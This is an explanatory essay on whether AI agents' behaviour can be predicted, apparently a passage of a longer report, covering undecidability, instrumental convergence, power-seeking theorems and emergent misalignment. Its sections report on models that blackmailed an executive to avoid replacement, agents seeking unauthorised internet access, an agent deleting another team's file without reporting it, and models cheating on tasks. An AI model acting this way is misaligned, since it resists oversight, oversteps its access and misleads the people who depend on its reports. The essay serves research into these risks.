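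A system's broad behaviour can be predictable even when its details are not, and physicists have a precise example. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to compute all million steps. Yampolskiy cites irreducibility as one reason programs are unpredictable. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked how much irreducibility matters to someone who needs only the broad picture. They studied cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

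Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, summarised each block as a single value, and looked for a coarser rule that would keep pace with the original. If A is the original rule, B the coarser one and C the act of summarising, the test is:

C(A run for T × t steps) = B run for t steps from C(start)

If one step of the coarser rule covers T steps of the original, summarising the cells after T original steps must give the same answer as summarising them at the start and running the coarser rule for one step. Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, meets this condition when cells are grouped in threes and each group counts as 1 only if all three cells are 1. Its coarser version is rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink from the edges and vanish, which anyone can predict without following the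 fine detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser versions of 240 of the 256 rules.

That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because not every coarser version is simple and nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, to be irreducible, and the predictable version they found for it is trivial, because every cell becomes 0 after one step. It reflects only the fact that the pattern 01010 can appear at the start of rule 110 but never afterward. An irreducible system can therefore have predictable features, but they may not be the ones people care about. A manager wants to know whether patients will get treated, and this result doesn't guarantee that a complex agent's predictable features include the answer.

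### Rice's theorem

Another argument for unpredictability comes from the theory of computation, and it doesn't depend on the agent being clever. Rice's theorem, from 1953, holds that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. "Never deletes a patient who still needs surgery" is such a property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem concerns what a program does, not how its code is written. It doesn't rule out checking whether a program is under a certain length, which a computer can do easily.

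The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for wrongful deletions. They could take any program P and write an agent that runs P and, if P ever stops, deletes a patient who needs surgery. The agent does nothing else harmful, so it is dangerous exactly when P stops. Checking the agent would therefore show whether P stops. Since no method can do that for every P, the perfect checker cannot exist.

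Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, sketch a proof of this kind for alignment in general. In their more intuitive version, an AI contains a copy of its own checker, runs it on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict.

Some writers draw sweeping conclusions from the theorem. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) lists verifying "aligned" AI among the tasks that can never be fully guaranteed. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that being an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a non-trivial property of behaviour. If so, no computable procedure, including one a system runs on itself, could certify all AGI systems and only those.

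Rice's theorem rules out a single method that answers such questions for every program, but it does not imply that any particular program is unpredictable. For example, we can be certain that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never delete a patient record. The theorem also applies equally to AI and accounting software. It would support a claim about a specific agent only if that agent were as hard to analyse as the worst cases, which the theorem does not show.

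### Agents built to be checkable

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and recommend avoiding the situation it describes, in which developers build an arbitrary AI and then ask whether it is aligned. They say developers should instead start from components that they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way.

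Systems that are certain to stop are also easier to check in principle. A simple neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then halts. If the input is L bits long, a tester could try all 2ᴸ possible inputs, although at 300 bits these outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. It requires less computation to use a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The filter guarantees acceptable outputs without predicting them, but someone still has to define "acceptable".

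Agents make prediction harder because they run in a loop, with each result feeding into the next step. Even if every step is certain to finish, an agent may keep taking steps forever. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network only four units wide, applied repeatedly to its own output, can carry out any computation that a computer can. The construction stores information in the digits of numbers between 0 and 1, so a real machine, which rounds its numbers, could only approximate it. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps so that the whole agent is certain to halt.

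Gumbau Mezquita replies that this helps only with a fixed system. A verifier can in principle check one finite system at one moment, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. But a general AI might rewrite itself, and no algorithm can tell for every such system whether a safety certificate will still hold after the next rewrite. On this view, having a second AI supervise the first would not help, because any AI able to audit a general AI is itself general and needs its own auditor.

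The claim about supervisors is open to doubt. An AI could be allowed to rewrite itself only when the rewrite comes with a proof of safety. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a small, simple program can check each step, so the checker can be far less capable than the AI. The checker would reject some safe rewrites because nobody had found a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita counts techniques like this as sacrifices because the AI loses some of its freedom to change. The disagreement with Melo and colleagues is therefore partly about whether an AI with such limits still counts as general, and people who only want a predictable agent may not mind if it doesn't.

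The practical difficulty of verification is a better reason for doubt than undecidability. Großmann lists results showing that even simple properties of common neural networks are hard to verify, meaning that no known method is sure to finish quickly on every large network. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that such barriers remain even when the verifier may tolerate a small error. These results again concern the worst case, and Großmann notes that restricted systems may be much easier to verify. But developers did not build today's large language models from parts with proven properties, so Melo and colleagues' advice is more about building AI differently than about checking the agents people already use.

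A proof's guarantee also applies only when its premises hold. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes machine-checked guarantees for systems built around language models, including one about how sensitive a system's numerical representation of a text is to small edits. The proof is mathematically sound, but the condition it relies on held for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short queries written to cause trouble, so the certificate guaranteed nothing for the remaining queries.

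The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal has a similar dependence on a larger scale. It combines a verifier with a model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. Großmann objects that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a lot to assume. For the hospital agent, someone would also have to define mathematically what it means for a patient to "still need" an operation.

### What a known goal leaves open

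A chess program can win in a vast number of final positions, and the players don't care which one it reaches. Outside games, people do care about such differences. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport, for example, would like to know whether the friend will run red lights. A goal in effect defines a set of acceptable end states. A capable agent will probably bring about one of them, but they can differ in every respect that the goal leaves out.

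Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. This alone doesn't make harm likely, since a capable agent doesn't choose its path at random. But a goal gives the agent no reason to avoid damaging anything the goal omits. The hospital manager specified a number of patients, a budget and a ban on improper removals. An agent could meet all three conditions by taking operating sessions away from patients who need new hips. If the manager added a condition to protect those patients, the agent might take sessions from others instead.

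Side effects can come even from an agent's efforts to behave well. Großmann imagines a model that must build a secure chat application without attacking any software. It notices a previously unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and avoids the faulty function with an unusual workaround. The model has done what its user wanted, but anyone who studies the workaround may learn where the flaw is.

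Researchers have tried to make agents avoid side effects that nobody listed. One proposal is for an agent to preserve the ability to carry out other tasks in future, which would discourage it from breaking things it has no instructions about. Großmann accepts that this can reduce side effects in controlled settings but considers it much harder in society at large. There, the agent would have to foresee how its actions affect what people can do later, which depends partly on how those people respond.

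## Do agents with different goals take the same intermediate steps?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals. For example, a hospital manager may not know whether an agent is trying to get patients treated or only to shorten the waiting list. Either way, the agent needs access to the surgeons' rotas and has to keep running until the end of June, so the manager can foresee some of what it will do without knowing its goal.

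In 2008, Omohundro set out an early version of the idea that agents with different goals tend to take the same intermediate steps, and Bostrom later generalised it. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that an agent will have unless something counteracts them. According to *Instrumental succession*, some critics objected that the word implies human motivation, and Bostrom restated the drives as instrumental values for a similar reason.

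### The argument

Their reasoning has the same form for each instrumental goal:

1. A rational agent tends to do whatever makes its final goal more likely to be achieved.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, a certain thing (call it X) makes the final goal more likely to be achieved.
3. A wide range of rational agents will therefore tend to pursue X.

The second premise needs separate support for each X. For self-preservation, the support is that an agent usually cannot work towards its goal once it has been shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. For goal preservation, the support is that an agent with a new goal will stop working towards the old one, as in the finality argument. For resource acquisition, the support is that money, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything.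 The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, owning a van makes a delivery more likely than having no transport, but stopping to buy one may make the delivery less likely than setting off on foot.

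### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced the phrase "a wide range of goals" with a count. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose between outcomes B, C and D. All four outcomes are permanent.

```
start ──┬── shut down ── A
        └── stay on ──┬── B
                      ├── C
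                      └── D
```

Suppose each goal assigns the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four outcomes in a different order, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible goals. Shutting down is best only when outcome A gets the 3, which happens in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them. Staying on is best for the other 18, or three-quarters.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Exchanging A's reward with B's turns any goal that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on. No two goals turn into the same one, so at least as many goals favour staying on as favour shutting down. Exchanging A's reward with C's or D's gives two more sets of goals that favour staying on, which is why the ratio here is three to one.

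The general theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Let R be any reward function, and let R′ stand for each different function obtained by shuffling R's rewards among the situations the agent can be in. Suppose the lasting outcomes of one action include a copy of the other action's outcomes, meaning that relabelling would turn the second set into part of the first. Suppose also that neither set overlaps with the outcomes available elsewhere. Then:

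|{R′ : the action with more outcomes is better}| ≥ |{R′ : the other action is better}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". The theorem guarantees only that the first number is at least as large as the second. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that extra options strengthen the tendency. They proved the three-quarters figure for a small environment with four lasting outcomes, and suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

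Turner and colleagues also defined power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. V* is the most reward it could collect from s onwards, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction keeps the total finite. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the agent's power is about 1/2 after shutting down, the average of one random draw, and about 3/4 after staying on, the average of the best of three draws.

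Gaining power is not always the best step. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest. They also caution that their results cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. They do not claim to have proved that a superintelligence would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned behaviour.

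### Gallow's random desires

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent may not do something even if it would help the agent reach its goals. Being a billionaire would help most people pursue their ends, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Some defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, while the thesis was meant to hold whatever those desires are.

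Gallow then tests the conclusion by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires assign a random number to each way the world could turn out. In any single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the three-to-one count, because that count involves a later choice. If staying on leads to one fixed outcome, or to a lottery that Sia cannot influence, Sia is as likely to prefer staying on as shutting down. If Sia can later choose among three outcomes, it compares shutting down with the best of the three. When all four numbers come from the same distribution, Sia prefers shutting down only a quarter of the time.

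Gallow therefore agrees that random desires favour actions that allow more choices later, but argues that this is different from favouring survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette. A Sia that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play.

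The best reply is that the bias can be very large. Gallow accepts that if Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take only one, it is very likely to wait on the first day, because waiting keeps all the later prizes available. Similar reasoning strongly favours avoiding shutdown if shutdown closes off thousands of outcomes. But whether a real agent faces such a choice depends on its situation, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent could face. Getting rid of humans, for instance, might leave an agent with fewer choices, since many of the decisions anyone faces are created by other people.

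### Thorstad on how much power an agent would seek

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees with Gallow that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, and adds that pursuing power is very different from pursuing enough of it to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but very few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that countries seek power without destroying every competitor. In Minsky's example, an AI takes over the planet to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians proved it with AI's help in November 2026 without any such takeover, although Minsky's example concerned an AI that cared about nothing else.

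Thorstad mainly disputes the premise that power, as the theorem defines it, comes at people's expense. For example, an agent that wants to save whales gains this kind of power whenever it becomes better able to save them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they do not prove it.

Thorstad also questions the counting, using an example that replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, which would give developers an easy way to make agents safe. But if a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as nearly identical, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The small tree has the same weakness. If we split "shut down"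 into four outcomes with separate rewards, one for each of four days, four goals in seven favour shutting down.

A defender could reply that hardly anyone cares which day a machine was switched off, whereas a running agent can change things that goals are often about. This is a good reason to count B, C and D separately and the four shutdowns together. However, it assumes something about which goals agents are likely to have, and Thorstad complains that the argument needs such assumptions but its proponents rarely defend them.

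### The timing problem

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that an agent that drops its goal has made a mistake in reasoning about means and ends.

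In an example from Southan, Ward and Semler, as simplified by a critic, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. They conclude that she never acts irrationally.

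In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the critic replies that Marian makes the mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall painted at that moment and must keep that goal in order to paint it. Southan answers that Marian can take the future into account and still regard an unpainted wall as irrelevant once she no longer wants it painted.

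Another participant expressed the difference as two quantities an agent might maximise:

E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …] or E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …]

Each s is the state of the world at a later time. V₀ is the agent's values now, and V₁ and V₂ are its values at those later times. An agent that maximises the first sum has a reason to protect its present goal. One that maximises the second would want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan does not accept that the argument requires the second kind of agent, because the argument's conclusion is only that dropping a goal is permissible.

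The critic's reply seems right about any agent that judges the future by its present values, as Gallow's Sia does. But whether developers will build such agents is an engineering question. The critic expects them to, partly because people are roughly like this and current AI systems seem to be too. Southan finds that plausible, but notes that relying on it means abandoning the original aim of predicting how any superintelligence would behave, however alien.

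### Possible goals and trained goals

Developers do not pick an agent's goal at random from every possible goal. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives an equally possible set of values, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the number of possible value systems that favor crime without making Thorstad any more likely to have one.

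Turner and colleagues anticipated this objection, writing that their count is a guide only when no other information is available. They added that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but may find it hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. A result about most possible goals is therefore weak evidence, by itself, about the goals that training produces.

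Russell's coffee example supports a narrower argument that doesn't require a count. Companies train agents to finish tasks, and an agent can finish few tasks once it is switched off. So even if training works as intended, the agent will have goals that shutdown would obstruct. But developers can also train agents to stop when told, and an agent that gives enough weight to stopping will stop even if that leaves a task unfinished.

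Thorstad expects language models to understand such limits. When GPT-4o was told to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is good evidence that the model can recognise an absurd plan, but weaker evidence about how a model behaves when it has a task, access to tools and something to lose.

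### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested such situations by giving 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model was instructed to promote American competitiveness. Emails in the account then showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

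Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In an adapted version of the test, OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so GPT-4o's sensible answer to Thorstad offers limited reassurance.

Many models still resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict with the company's aims. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, blackmail almost disappeared. This comparison is the study's best evidence for an instrumental explanation, because the models could have exploited the affair in either case.

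In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI "scheming" more generally. They compare it to 1960s and 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behaviour. They ask for clear hypotheses, proper control conditions and more care with words that imply beliefs or intentions. Anthropic ran its scenarios repeatedly and varied the conditions, which answers part of this criticism. The objection that such scenarios are contrived is stronger, since Anthropic deliberately left the models few options other than failure or harm. A model may also have treated the affair as a plot cue that it was supposed to use.

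Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with a test. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the gap does not show that believing the scenario caused the blackmail.

A later incident was less contrived. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had unintentionally given them tasks they couldn't solve legitimately. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, though they had no specific plan for using it to cheat. Seeking a resource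 before having a specific use for it is close to what Omohundro predicted. But the agents didn't always protect themselves, as some gave up their own working environments to pass information to others.

Neither case tests convergence very directly. In Anthropic's main comparison, the models came from different developers but had the same assigned goal, and the agents in the 2026 incident were working on similar tasks. A direct test would give agents very different final goals, put them in the same situation, and check whether they took the same steps.

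### What an observer can predict

The thesis is most useful for predicting what agents with long, open-ended tasks will do. An agent that has to keep waiting times low for years has more reason to seek lasting access to the rotas than one that has to send a single batch of text messages. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and has no use for advanced technology because building it would delay the milk. An agent also has less reason to preserve itself if a replacement would do the job just as well, unless it cares about being the one to do it.

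Even for a long task, the prediction covers only what an agent will tend to seek, not how hard it will try or what means it will use. The hospital agent might ask the manager for access to the rotas, guess a password or persuade another agent to share the data. If it learned that the manager planned to switch it off, it might argue against the decision, copy itself to another computer or finish its notes for whoever takes over.

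## Can an agent's goals be predicted from its training?

Developers know what they rewarded an agent for in training, but they may not be able to work out its goals from that record, because the same rewards can fit several goals. The hospital agent, for example, would score equally well in simulation whether it pursued treatment or a short list. Such goals lead to different behaviour only when people use the agent in situations that differ from those of its training and testing, a difference known as distribution shift. If the agent stays competent after the shift but pursues a goal its developers did not intend, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

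### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, and the agent earned its reward by reaching the coin, so the goals "get the coin" and "go to the right end" fitted the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random positions, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

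Watching more of the training would not have revealed which goal the agent had learned, because both goals led to the same behaviour there. Varying the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. But developers can vary only the features they think of, and for the hospital agent they would have to think of every way a name can leave a list.

### Emergent misalignment

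An engineer could have guessed the unintended goal in CoinRun, which was closely related to the intended one. A much stranger case involves language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

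Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time, as expected. Its answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, also changed. Some said that AI should enslave humans, some gave dangerous or illegal advice, and some praised Nazi ideology. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50% when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

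The researchers ran three comparisons to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, although they did comply with such requests. The third comparison kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class about security, and again the models did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same, the model must have learned something from the apparent intent behind it. In the original training, the assistant slipped flaws into the work of an unsuspecting user, whereas in the third comparison it supplied flawed code that the user had requested.

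The effect does not depend on code. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations often included 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The resulting model gave misaligned answers most often when a question's format resembled the training examples. Another version misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A tester whose questions lacked that format and the trigger might have passed both models.

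The 20% rate does not measure how likely such a model is to misbehave in an ordinary job. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that reported rates depend strongly on which questions researchers ask.

### Did anyone see it coming?

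Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts also failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey, one with a plan fixed in advance. The survey is unusually direct evidence about prediction because it does not rely on people's memories of what they had expected.

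Reading the training data more closely might not have helped either. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, discusses a study that added 90 harmless biographical facts to a model's training, such as a person's favourite soup or composer. A thorough safety audit would have found nothing wrong with the data. But the facts all matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify itself as him.

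*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an even less visible way that training can misalign a model. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Developers often train one model on the output of another, so to predict a model's goals they would need to know where its training data came from as well as what it contains.

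### What researchers have explained since

The most developed explanation is that a language model learns many personas, including malicious ones, from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of them. When OpenAI repeated the insecure-code study, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

Experiments on models' internal activity support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of patterns that existed before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning drew on with each of four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing those patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*,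 Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also turned the behaviour on and off in four models by strengthening or weakening single features. These experiments change the suspected cause directly, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation.

They leave open why training picks the broad change over the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* partly explains this by showing that the broad solution is more stable and more efficient. A model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but according to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier account of the same work, the researchers had to penalise changes in other domains to achieve this. Without that penalty, training more easily produced a model that gave bad advice in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the question as contested. Some researchers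 point to personas, others to the intent or context that the data implies, and others to the training process.

Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on relevant documents written by people did not reliably cause the effect, whereas fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. Much of the evidence comes from data that other models generated, so a developer using ordinary human text may face a smaller risk.

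Prediction has improved a little. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from the internal activity that the test questions produced beforehand. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes models trained to answer questions about what a given set of examples would do to them. They beat simpler methods on the less surprising cases, including emergent misalignment, but the researchers had too few hard cases to test them on. Misalignment can also be detected earlier. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* reports signs of it in a model's internal activity when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the best tests of behaviour began to detect it at 50% or more. All of this work concerns an effect that researchers already know about, and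 the survey suggests that experts may not anticipate the next one.

### How much current models cheat

Ordinary training can also teach a model reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose, because a shortcut that fools the scoring system earns the same reward as honest work. Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

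The rates for seven of the 20 models come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
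| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Knowing that a developer trained a model with rewards is therefore little help in predicting how much the model will cheat. Even knowing which developer trained it gives only a rough idea, since the cheating rates of Google's three models range from 8% to nearly 63%.

A low rate of cheating on one test may not carry over to another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a lowest rate of 0% among 13 models. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one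 coding test. The models and tasks differ, so these results don't show which test is the better guide to a model's behavior.

Cawley (2026) covers Gray Swan's results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which suggests that small cheats are a warning about higher-stakes settings. An Anthropic study from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, offers some support for this. In it, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

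### Goal drift over long tasks

An agent can also move away from its assigned goal while it works, without further training. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested for it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents a goal in their standing instructions and then put them under pressure to pursue competing ones. Every model drifted to some degree, but the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in the hardest setting.

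The drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the record of the task got longer. That looks more like habit than the reasoned change of goal that Totschnig describes. A hospital agent that had spent weeks rearranging rotas might keep doing so after its instructions called for something else. Those models are now old, and agents work on much longer tasks, so the 100,000-token figure is little help in predicting how soon a current agent would drift.

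### Do failing agents pursue a steady goal at all?

In both misgeneralisation and drift, a misbehaving agent still seems to pursue a goal, though not the one its developers wanted. But Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse harmful behaviour that is not directed at a goal. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent such models are, using 175 clear questions that were either high-stakes or easy to answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

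Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, while GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked who it was, the fine-tuned model gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. The model trained on Hitler's biography contradicted itself less but did not hold a steady persona either. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

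This is evidence against the idea that the model has become a consistent villain, but not against the finding that personas are involved. However, the insecure-code model also lost 16 points on a mathematics test, so some of its contradictions may come from general damage. Other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked more generally whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

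error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how far its results spread around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model fails in the same way every time, while 1 means its average is right and all the error comes from inconsistency between runs.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes, which let them compare large and small models. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

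The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more inconsistent but about as accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy and did not appear in the Llama 3 family. In the optimiser experiment, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

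### How much comes from the measure?

Consider a software test that an agent either passes or fails. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the agent's success rate. The right result is always 1, so the squared error is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, and its average is 1 − p. The agent's average score is p, which falls short of the target by 1 − p. This gives:

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

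variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

So on a single test, error-incoherence is simply the success rate:

| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
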